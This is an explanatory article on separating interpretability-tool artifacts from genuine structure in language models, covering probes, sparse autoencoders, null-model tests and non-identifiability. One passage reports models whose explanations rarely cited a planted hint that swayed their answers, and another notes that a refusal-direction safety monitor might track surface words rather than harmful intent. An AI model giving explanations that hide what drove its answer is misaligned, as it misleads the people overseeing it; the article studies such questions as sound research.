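# Telling measurement-tool artifacts from genuine model structure in interpretability

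## What interpretability tools measure and how they can mislead

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs, by examining its internals as well as its behavior. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people design the training procedure but do not specify what the network learns from it. Most of the tools researchers use to find out are small models fitted to the network's internal numbers, or procedures with settings that someone has to choose, so a tool's result may not match what the network contains. An artifact is a result that the tool, its training or its scoring would have produced even if the network lacked the claimed structure.

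### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, it has 512 entries. The numbers the network computes as it processes the text are its activations.

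A single entry in an activation vector usually doesn't stand for one thing. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and in the residual stream there is little reason to expect features (properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French") to line up with single entries. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If the network stores more features than that, measuring one feature also picks up traces of others, which does little harm as long as each feature is absent from most inputs.

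*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features, a and b, are each independently 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0, and both are stored in the single number h = a − b. Setting negative values of h to zero gives a readout of a, and doing the same with −h gives a readout of b. These readouts fail only when both features are 1, which happens with probability p². At p = 1%, they recover about 99% of each feature's variance, whereas the best linear readout recovers half for any p. A researcher who tried only linear readouts would wrongly conclude that h stores these features badly.

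### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. The researcher picks a property, such as part of speech, labels some inputs for it, and trains the probe on the resulting activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds a hidden layer and can fit more complicated relations. High accuracy on new inputs shows that a classifier can extract the label from the activations, but the model itself may never extract it.

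Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, and their purpose is to undo superposition. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds an activation vector from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Up to notation, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the standard form for an activation vector x as

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E is the encoder matrix, D is the decoder matrix, and b and c are learned offsets. The vector f holds one number for each dictionary entry, or latent, and there are usually many more latents than x has entries. The function σ sets most of the numbers in f to zero. Each latent has a row of E, which determines when it fires, and a column of D, its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to its value. Training minimizes the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activation and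 its reconstruction, while encouraging f to be sparse.

The original recipe takes σ to be the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero, and adds a penalty on the sum of the latents' values (their L1 norm), weighted by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

This penalty depends on how large the latents are as well as on how many are active, so training shrinks the values of latents that fire correctly, which makes the reconstruction worse. Training can also lower the penalty without reducing the number of active latents. For example, halving every latent's value and doubling every decoder column halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers usually prevent this by holding decoder columns to unit length.

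TopK SAEs need no sparsity penalty because they keep only the k largest latents for each token and zero the rest. This fixes the number of active latents, so an uninformative token gets as many as a complicated one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this by keeping the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so that k becomes an average. In their trained SAE, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. Rajamanoharan's team introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent, zero the values below it and leave those above it unchanged. Their penalty counts the active latents (the L0 norm) regardless of their size.

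An intervention changes activations while the model runs, and the researcher compares the output with and without the change. Ablation removes a component or direction by setting it to zero or to its average. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that fires on apostrophes, the prediction that fell most was for the token "s", as expected if the latent helps the model finish words like "let's". Activation patching copies all or part of an internal state from one run into another. The same team ran a model on a sentence in which Alice gives a snack to Bob, ran it again with Vanessa in Bob's place, and copied selected latent values from the Vanessa run into the Bob run. They then measured how closely the patched predictions matched those of the Vanessa run, and how many latents this took.

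Steering pushes an activation along a chosen direction, or holds a latent at a chosen value, to change the model's output. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of SAE evaluations, includes a test of this kind. The experimenter finds latents that fire more on biology text than on ordinary text and clamps them to negative values whenever they fire. The result is good if the model becomes less accurate on biology questions but keeps its other knowledge.

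### The usual scores

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers have to grade SAEs on proxies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits these proxies.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. It gives more weight to directions along which activations vary more, even when those directions hardly affect the output.

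Loss recovered is about the output. The researcher substitutes the reconstruction for the activation in the middle of a run and measures how well the model still predicts the next token. Write H for the model's ordinary prediction loss, H₁ for its loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ for its loss when the activation is ablated altogether. Then

loss recovered = (H₀ − H₁) / (H₀ − H)

A score of 1 means that the substitution did no damage, and 0 means that it did as much damage as ablation. A more destructive ablation raises H₀ and therefore the score, so a score based on setting activations to zero, as in SAEBench, is not comparable with one based on setting them to their average.

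To produce an auto-interpretability score, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires and describes what they share. A model then uses the description to predict where the latent fires. Some versions report the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and others report the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions. Zero is a poor baseline for the correlation version because Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that an SAE with random, untrained weights had correlations markedly worse than those of trained SAEs but clearly nonzero.

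Sparse probing measures whether a few latents carry a named concept. The researcher picks the k latents (often just one) whose average values differ most between examples with and without the concept, and trains a linear probe on those alone.

The cosine similarity of two decoder directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Researchers usually use it to decide whether two SAEs have found the same latent. On synthetic data, where the experimenter chose the true directions, it can also measure how close an SAE came to them. Chanin pairs decoder directions with true ones so that the pairs match as well as possible overall, then averages the similarity across pairs.

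### Four sources other than the trained model

A high score or a meaningful-looking latent may reflect a pattern that was already in the input data. Chess makes this easy to check because anyone can compute the true position from the moves. Shi and colleagues recount an earlier study by Karvonen's group in which the reconstruction of the board at layer 1 of a chess-playing model scored 0.52. Part of any position is pieces that have not moved yet, and when the experimenters masked the starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. In the same study, probes for castling rights reached 0.89 on a network with random weights. Castling rights correlate with the move number and the syntax of the transcript, so a probe can predict them well without any representation of the board.

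A network's architecture can produce structure in an interpretability tool's output without any training. A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most to a classifier's output, often using the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed such maps for an untrained toy network with one small filter of random weights, and the maps traced the edges of the objects in the picture. This happened because the gradient at a pixel in this network depends only on which nearby units are switched on, and that pattern stays the same across an evenly colored patch but changes at an edge.

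A tool's training objective can also create artifacts. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate latents for "pig" and "mammal" needs two active latents whenever a pig comes up. Because training rewards sparsity, the SAE can learn to represent both with the pig latent and use the mammal latent only for other mammals. This is called feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" but may fire on 95% of the tokens that start with S and fail to fire on an arbitrary 5%. Someone who took that latent at face value would report a strange gap in how the model represents spelling, though the sparsity objective alone is enough to produce it.

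Relying on a single score can also lead researchers to report improvements that aren't real. Spurious correlation removal, one of the SAEBench scores, begins with a classifier trained on deliberately biased data in which, for example, every doctor is male. The experimenter zeroes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin found that with 500 latents zeroed, this score falls as an SAE trains, so an untrained SAE scores better than a trained one. Chanin also built a perfect SAE by hand for synthetic data, with 4,096 of the true directions and exactly correct values. Shi and colleagues report that at the score's standard setting, this SAE ranked below 11 of 35 SAEs trained the ordinary way.

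### The puzzle of dense latents

SAEs are supposed to produce latents that fire rarely, but trained SAEs tend to contain some dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of latents were dense in SAEs with about 131,000 latents, or fewer than 80 per SAE. Dense latents make up a much larger share of the latents active on a given token. If 80 latents each fired on a tenth of tokens, they would account for an average of eight active latents per token, out of fewer than 100 in these SAEs.

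Dense latents may be a by-product of SAE training. Rajamanoharan's team found more of them in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated SAEs, which determine separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. If the choice of SAE changes how many dense latents appear, the SAE is responsible for at least some of them. Dense latents also tend to be less interpretable than other latents, as one might expect of training artifacts.

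The other possibility is that the model really does keep some information in the residual stream nearly all the time. For instance, the current token's position in the sentence is relevant to almost every prediction. If the model stores that position in a fixed direction, an accurate SAE should have a latent that fires constantly, and the latent's density would reflect the model itself. High firing rates are consistent with both explanations, so they can't show which is right. To distinguish them, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the subspace that dense latents span and trained a new SAE on what was left.

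### Random weights and meaningless labels

Doubts of this kind predate the use of SAEs on language models. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues took trained image classifiers and replaced their learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, recomputing the saliency maps at each step. A map that explains what a network has learned should change greatly as those weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps did change, as did those from a method named GradCAM. Maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM did not change, no matter how many layers were randomized, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model or training. Integrated gradients, a method that multiplies gradients by the input, fell in between. The bird in the test photograph was still visible in its maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the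 signed correlation between the old and new maps had dropped to zero almost at once. The team concluded that looking at the maps is not enough to evaluate them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the outcome depends on the task and the data. Guided backpropagation passes on purpose-built images in which only one of several objects determines the label. This weakens the 2018 result as evidence about particular methods, but the test is still useful when run on data similar to the data in question.

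Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, applied a similar idea to probes. They worried that a flexible enough probe could learn part-of-speech tagging by itself, whatever the activations held. So they assigned each distinct word a random tag, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags from the activations of the language model ELMo. An MLP probe got 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, while a linear probe got 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. The probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the MLP's selectivity was only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by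 only 0.1 points. The control also complicated a comparison between layers, because linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

Random labels are not a perfect control either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe rather than the representation. The objection is reasonable, because activations that preserve each word's identity make it easy to memorize a tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang had themselves suggested that easier access to word identity might explain the first layer's small lead in accuracy.

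Researchers still use control tasks, and they design the labels around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched. Earlier states work more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the paper compares the probes with controls trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B led by an average of 0.284, and those on Qwen 2.5 7B led by 0.263.

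## State the claim and its rival explanation before choosing a control

If the researchers in the chain-of-thought study had shuffled their control labels across positions, the control would have been easier to beat, and probes that beat it might still have been detecting only position. Every control rules out some rival explanations but not others, so the right choice depends on the claim and on what else could have produced the result.

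### Five claims about one finding

Suppose a linear probe on layer 12 of a chat model predicts whether the model will refuse a request. A researcher could describe this result with five claims of different strengths, each with its own rival explanation.

| Claim | What the researcher says | What might be true instead |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible | Training the probe again, with a new seed and new requests, gives nearly the same direction. | The direction depends on the seed or the sample. |
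| Present | The layer-12 activations contain information that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. | The probe memorized its training examples. |
| Learned | Training created this information. | Harmful requests contain words like "bomb", and even a random network passes word identity along. |
| Used | The model's refusals depend on this direction. | The model ignores this direction, and a disturbance of the same size in any direction changes its answers. |
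| Unique | No other description of how the model refuses fits as well. | Several directions or circuits fit equally well. |

Some of these claims can be true when earlier ones are false. A transformer with random weights still gives every token its own vector, so a probe can tell from the activations whether a request contains the word "bomb". If a trained model refuses partly because of that word, it uses information that was already in the input and that training did not have to create. Training can also create information that no later part of the model uses. A result can also be reproducible without describing the trained model. For example, Guided BackProp produced much the same map whatever weights the network had.

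Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also use refusal as their example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that a probe that decodes refusal from a layer doesn't show that the layer computes it. If replacing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. That doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The team coded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half as stronger than the evidence. That count depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" causally, which may not be the intended meaning, so it is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

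### The dead salmon

A well-known warning about missing controls comes from neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested whether the signal in each voxel, a small cube of the scanned volume, changed between photographs and rest. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if there is no real effect. At a threshold of 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight. Once the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a threshold of 0.25.

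*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. It calls a result a dead salmon when a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The team gave the language model BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, and averaged the token vectors in each sentence. At every layer, they tested whether the main directions of variation correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05, and a simple probe also predicted sentiment with some success, even though the network had never been trained.

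The team deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, to show what a careless analysis returns. If the correction were applied, they don't expect the correlations to survive it. They consider this the easy case. A harder case is an effect that is far too large to be due to chance but also appears in a random network.

### Four failure modes

To separate the ways an explanation can go wrong, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as a simplified stand-in for the network, which has to answer questions about the network correctly. The researcher chooses which questions matter, which explanations are admissible, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

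L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

For a linear probe, the admissible explanations are linear classifiers, each question is what an input's label is, given its activations, and D is the classification loss. For a circuit (a part of the network that is supposed to explain some behavior), the questions are what the network outputs, and D is how much the output changes when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit.

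Estimation error arises because researchers work with limited data, so the explanation that scores best in their sample may not have the lowest L overall. It includes results that change with the seed, the dataset or the tool's settings, as well as flukes from running many tests, such as the salmon's active voxels.

Misspecification means that even the best admissible explanation has a high L. In the earlier example, where h = a − b stores two features, a researcher who admits only linear readouts of those features has this problem, and more data won't help.

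Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations share the lowest L, so we can't use the data to choose between them, however much we have.

In the last failure mode, the researcher claims something they did not measure. For example, they measure whether a probe can decode a concept, then report that the network computes it. The random BERT result has this problem as well as estimation error, because even a correlation that survived correction would not show that the network computes sentiment.

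Standard statistical methods address estimation error, and a richer class of explanations can reduce misspecification. The paper recommends testing against null models for much of the mismatch problem.

### The test, step by step

A null model is a system that lacks the claimed structure but keeps everything else as far as possible. The test goes as follows:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how good the explanation is, such as a probe's accuracy on new inputs.
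2. Build B null models, for instance by drawing new random weights B times.
3. Run the full analysis on each null model. This includes training the tool and picking the best layer or latent, if the researcher did that for the real model.
4. Compute the same statistic for every null model.
5. Count the null models that score at least as high as the real one, and calculate

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

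Adding one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the real model as one more draw. If the real model were no different from the B null models, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 models. It would therefore come first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can return. The test is valid for any B, and extra null models only make smaller p-values possible.

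Suppose a probe for refusal reaches 85% accuracy on a balanced test set, where guessing would give 50%. The researcher then builds 19 null models, and the same probe averages 80% on them, with a best score of 83%. Since no null model matches the real one, p = 1/20, or 0.05, the lowest value possible with 19 null models. The result is still statistically respectable, but the researcher can attribute only about 5 of the 35 points above chance to training. The other 30 come from things that the null models share with the real one, probably the words in the requests. If one null model had scored 86%, p would have been 2/20, or 0.10.

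The lead over the null models can also vanish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared sentiment probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 re-randomized copies. The probes on trained BERT easily beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they reliably beat the probes on the copies.

### Choosing the null model

The paper lists several null models. They answer different questions, so a researcher should say which one a result beat.

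| Null model | What it keeps | Rival explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| New random weights throughout | Architecture and inputs | The architecture and the inputs produce the result without training. |
| New random weights in one block (one layer's components) | The rest of the trained model | The result has nothing to do with what this block learned. |
| Random rotation of the activations | All lengths and angles | Any set of axes would look as meaningful as the model's own neurons. |
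| Early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) | Whatever the model learned by then | The structure appears before the ability that it is supposed to explain. |
| Shuffled labels | The trained model and its activations | The tool could have fitted any labels. |

A test is uninformative if its null doesn't fit the claim. A linear probe performs as well on rotated activations as on the originals, because training can rotate its weights to compensate, so a random rotation is no test of the probe. Shuffled labels are too easy for the refusal probe to beat. Even if the probe only detects words like "bomb", it will beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a wide margin, because those words correlate with the real labels. Shuffling can support the claim that the information is present, but comparison with a model that has random weights is a better test of whether the trained model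 learned it.

Most of these nulls need little compute. Rotating activations, re-randomizing a block or shuffling labels takes at most one extra pass through the model. Nulls need much more compute when the tool itself takes long to train, as an SAE does, because the researcher has to train a new one on each null model.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes a case in which the choice of null changed the verdict. The experiment put a hint before each multiple-choice question, saying that an expert had settled on a certain option, which was always wrong. The hint made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely gave the expert as the reason. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation used the hint anyway.

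In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that almost perfectly recovered which option the hint named (R² = 0.95). Intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry, and this held for all three seeds. Eftekharizadeh also ran the same fitting procedure with the hint labels scrambled, and the resulting direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with edits of similar size. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the hint named. The random direction was a weak control because it wasn't fitted to anything, whereas the scrambled-label direction came from the same fitting procedure and differed only in the labels used.

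Eftekharizadeh recommends reporting the difference between the two effects:

specificity = effect of the tested intervention − effect of the matched null

Some mismatches always remain, so the paper also asks researchers to measure them, especially the actual size of each intervention's edit. It fixes the null and the layer before anyone looks at an intervention's effect, because choosing the layer where the intervention works best selects for a favorable result. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies a similar standard to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The paper would not assign a head a meaning without a matched intervention, even if the head matters to the model's behavior and carries decodable information.

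### Correcting for many tests

Interpretability tools give researchers thousands of things to test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone checks each of an SAE's 16,384 latents for an association with refusal and reports those with p below 0.05. If no latent has any real association, about 819 will still pass by chance (16,384 × 0.05). A researcher who read through them would surely find a plausible story for some.

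The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.000003. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive, at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. But in the fuller journal version of the salmon study, Bennett and colleagues note that the correction can be too strict and hide real effects when tests are strongly correlated, as they are for neighboring voxels. Tests on latents that fire on similar text have the same problem.

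A less strict option is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/16,384, and accepts every result up to that rank. A researcher who obtains 200 latents this way should expect at most about 10 to be false positives, which is often acceptable for a list of candidates to study further.

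Correcting for multiple comparisons is difficult with only a few null models. With 19, p can't fall below 0.05, and reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 latents would take more than 327,000. Comparing a single number from each network, such as the strongest association among all its latents, requires fewer null models. Each null model then has as many chances to produce a fluke as the real model had.

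Correction also doesn't fix a separate error that Bennett and colleagues describe, in which researchers select voxels for their high correlation and then report the correlation from the same data. The reported figure is too high because selection favors voxels whose correlation was raised by noise. A researcher who picks the latent that best predicts refusal should measure how well it predicts refusal on requests that weren't used to pick it.

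### What beating a null model leaves open

A null model that removes too much is too easy to beat. Randomizing the weights removes what the model learned about sentiment, but also what it learned about grammar, topic and everything else. If reviews of horror films tend to be negative, a trained model could beat a random one at predicting sentiment by representing only genre. A low p-value would correctly show that training made a difference, but it would not support the claim about sentiment. The researcher would need a null model that preserves genre information, or a test set in which genre and sentiment are unrelated.

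A null model can also keep too much of the structure being tested. If an early checkpoint has already learned that structure, it will score as well as the final model, and the researcher may wrongly discard a real finding. Failing to beat any null model is weaker evidence that the structure is absent than it looks. When part-of-speech probes on some BERT layers did no better than probes on random networks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warned against concluding that those layers lack the information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings, the vectors the model starts with, and remains after passing through random layers. The information is present, and the test only failed to show that the later layers had added to it. Eftekharizadeh likewise treats a failed control as "not established" for the route tested, because the model might use the information through another route.

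No null model can resolve non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The output therefore always equals X. Setting B to zero leaves the output unchanged, so a circuit containing only A explains the behavior perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only B. A null model would not help choose between them, because both have the same perfect score and would get the same p-value. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help either, because they are the same size.

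Intervening on the nodes helps separate the candidate circuits. If the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving the circuit that contains both nodes. More varied interventions can only narrow the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

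The number of candidates can be enormous. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They enumerated its circuits and found 85 that reproduced the behavior perfectly. Each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect ways to map them onto the network, including some for each algorithm. Increasing the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks in these experiments had exactly one candidate explanation.

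These are toy networks, and training one on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Large models also do many things at once, so they might be less ambiguous than the XOR network suggests. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and researchers have since proved that an unrestricted mapping can align almost any algorithm with almost any network. Anyone who claims that an explanation is unique should say which alternatives they searched.

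### Whether uniqueness matters

Researchers disagree about how serious non-identifiability is because they want different things from an explanation. A realist thinks the network implements a particular algorithm and wants to find it, so evidence that fits several algorithms is a serious problem. A pragmatist wants an explanation that helps predict or control the network, and accepts that several may do so. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

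*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sides with the pragmatists, but argues that once a researcher has chosen the questions an explanation must answer, how well it answers them is objective. It says researchers should report all the explanations that do equally well. It also says pragmatists need null models, because a usefulness benchmark can produce false positives too. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

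Joshi and colleagues are less comfortable with a wholly pragmatic approach. They respond to a proposal by Nanda and colleagues, also from December 2025, that researchers should judge interpretability by success on well-chosen proxy tasks. They object that success on a proxy carries over to the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would lead to success on the proxy but failure on the goal. They cite SAE-based probes that worked on the data used to train them but failed when the data changed.

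This seems right but incomplete, and it narrows the disagreement. A pragmatist who wants to use the refusal direction as a safety monitor can give up the claim that the direction is unique. But the direction might track harmful intent, or it might track words like "bomb", and the monitor's value depends on which explanation is correct. The two explanations lead to the same predictions for ordinary requests but different predictions for a harmful request phrased politely.

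## Run the same tool on an untrained network

An untrained network is the natural null model for claims about what training created. The comparison is simple for a probe because researchers can score it against labels, but they often judge SAEs by how well a language model can describe their latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues report that in many settings these scores hardly depend on whether the network has been trained.

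### Similar scores for trained and random networks

The team used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five variants of each.

| Variant | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Trained | Left the model as it was. |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) of the same mean and variance. |
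| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained matrices that turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into predictions. |
| Step 0 | Used the weights saved before the first training step. |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. |

They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each variant, with 64 latents for every entry in the activation vector and k = 32. They then had a version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, describe 100 random latents from each SAE. They scored the descriptions by fuzzing, in which a judge, also a language model, is given passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to decide whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an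 incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

The curves for trained and random networks were similar, while the noise control stayed near chance. In samples from the largest model, sixteen latents from the noise control averaged 0.49, and none scored above 0.57. Ten latents from layers 0 to 16 of the network with random weights and trained embeddings averaged 0.83, compared with 0.92 for ten from the same layers of the trained network. Ten latents from each are too few to measure the gap between the two networks, but both averages are far above the noise control's.

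The networks fell into much the same groups when compared by explained variance. Loss recovered can't be used for this comparison because a random network predicts text very badly with or without the SAE's reconstruction in place of its activations.

The pattern persisted when the team used ten times as much SAE training data and when they changed the dictionary size and k. One of these checks also raises doubts about the auto-interpretability score, which had already differed little between trained and untrained networks. For Pythia-1B, the team trained SAEs with only two latents per activation entry and k = 4. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard ones, but their scores were similar.

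### Why random networks produce readable latents

The noise control helps explain the result. It had trained weights, but no token had a consistent vector, and the judge could not use the descriptions. When the team randomized every weight, including the embeddings, each token still had the same starting vector wherever it appeared, and the judge could use the descriptions. So the score seems to depend on a consistent link between tokens and vectors, which any transformer has before training.

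That link has to survive many layers of random computation. Heap and colleagues use a toy model to show how it could. Suppose that an input vector x is a combination of a few active features,

x = Dz + ε

where z lists the feature values, most of them close to zero, D holds the feature directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Multiplying by W changes the feature directions from D to WD but leaves the feature values z unchanged. An SAE learns its directions from the data, so it can find the same features after the multiplication as before it, as long as W doesn't squash different directions together.

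Transformers also contain nonlinear steps, so the team tested a small random MLP. They packed 512 features into 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and trained SAEs on these vectors before and after the MLP. They did the same with Gaussian vectors that contained no features. Before the MLP, the SAEs could represent the feature-based vectors much more sparsely than the Gaussian ones at the same explained variance, but after it the difference was small. A random MLP therefore seems to give its output a fairly sparse structure regardless of the input. Real word vectors and matching Gaussian data also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random MLP.

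Random layers may therefore preserve sparse structure, add to it, or both, and the team leaves open which effect matters more in transformers. A random layer might make i.i.d. noise sparser and so easier to reconstruct, but it's hard to see why that would make it easier to describe, so token identity seems the likelier source of the high auto-interpretability scores. The noise control can't settle this because it used trained weights, not random ones.

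### Token entropy separates the networks

In the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B, one latent fires on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical training devices and Asics shoes. It is easy to describe, but a text search for "trainers" would find the same passages. In a network with fully random weights, another latent fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model's description was that it fires on nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

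Heap and colleagues suspected that latents from random networks were generally this simple, and used token entropy to check. For each latent, take the passages where it fires most strongly and let π(v) be the share of its total activation that falls on token v. Then

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

with the sum running over the vocabulary. H is zero for a latent that fires on a single token and grows as its activation spreads over more of them. With natural logarithms, a latent that spreads its activation evenly over eight tokens has H = log 8, or about 2.1. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use a variant that counts how often a latent fires on each token across all the test text, so values from the two papers aren't comparable.

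In the trained models, average entropy rose with depth, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. The noise control had high entropy at every layer because its latents fired on all sorts of tokens for no apparent reason. High entropy is therefore no sign of abstraction unless the latent also has a good description. These examples from Pythia-6.9B show the combinations, with entropies on the paper's own scale:

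| Network | Layer | Where the latent fires | Entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0 | The fragment "Kre", as in "Kreiger" | 0.009 | 0.961 |
| Trained | 16 | House numbers in European addresses | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 16 | "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 4 | Parts of "Oscar", "scarred" and "Escarrer" | 0.347 | 0.620 |
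| Noise control | 16 | No obvious pattern | 0.549 | 0.485 |

In the random networks, entropy and score were negatively correlated across the sampled latents, so the more tokens a latent fired on, the worse its description worked. The correlation was weaker in the trained network, which also had latents with both high entropy and high scores, like the one for house numbers.

Token entropy, which Heap and colleagues call a preliminary measure, misses one kind of abstraction. A latent that fires on "bank" only when the word refers to a river would have an entropy of zero, even though the network has to use context to identify that meaning. For a latent that fires on only one token, a researcher could also check whether it fires on every occurrence of that token or only in some contexts.

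### Experiments that found clear differences

Some earlier experiments seem to contradict this result. In 2023, researchers trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and on a copy in which they had shuffled the entries of each weight matrix. The SAE trained on the shuffled copy had many single-token latents, and the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the data alone could explain.

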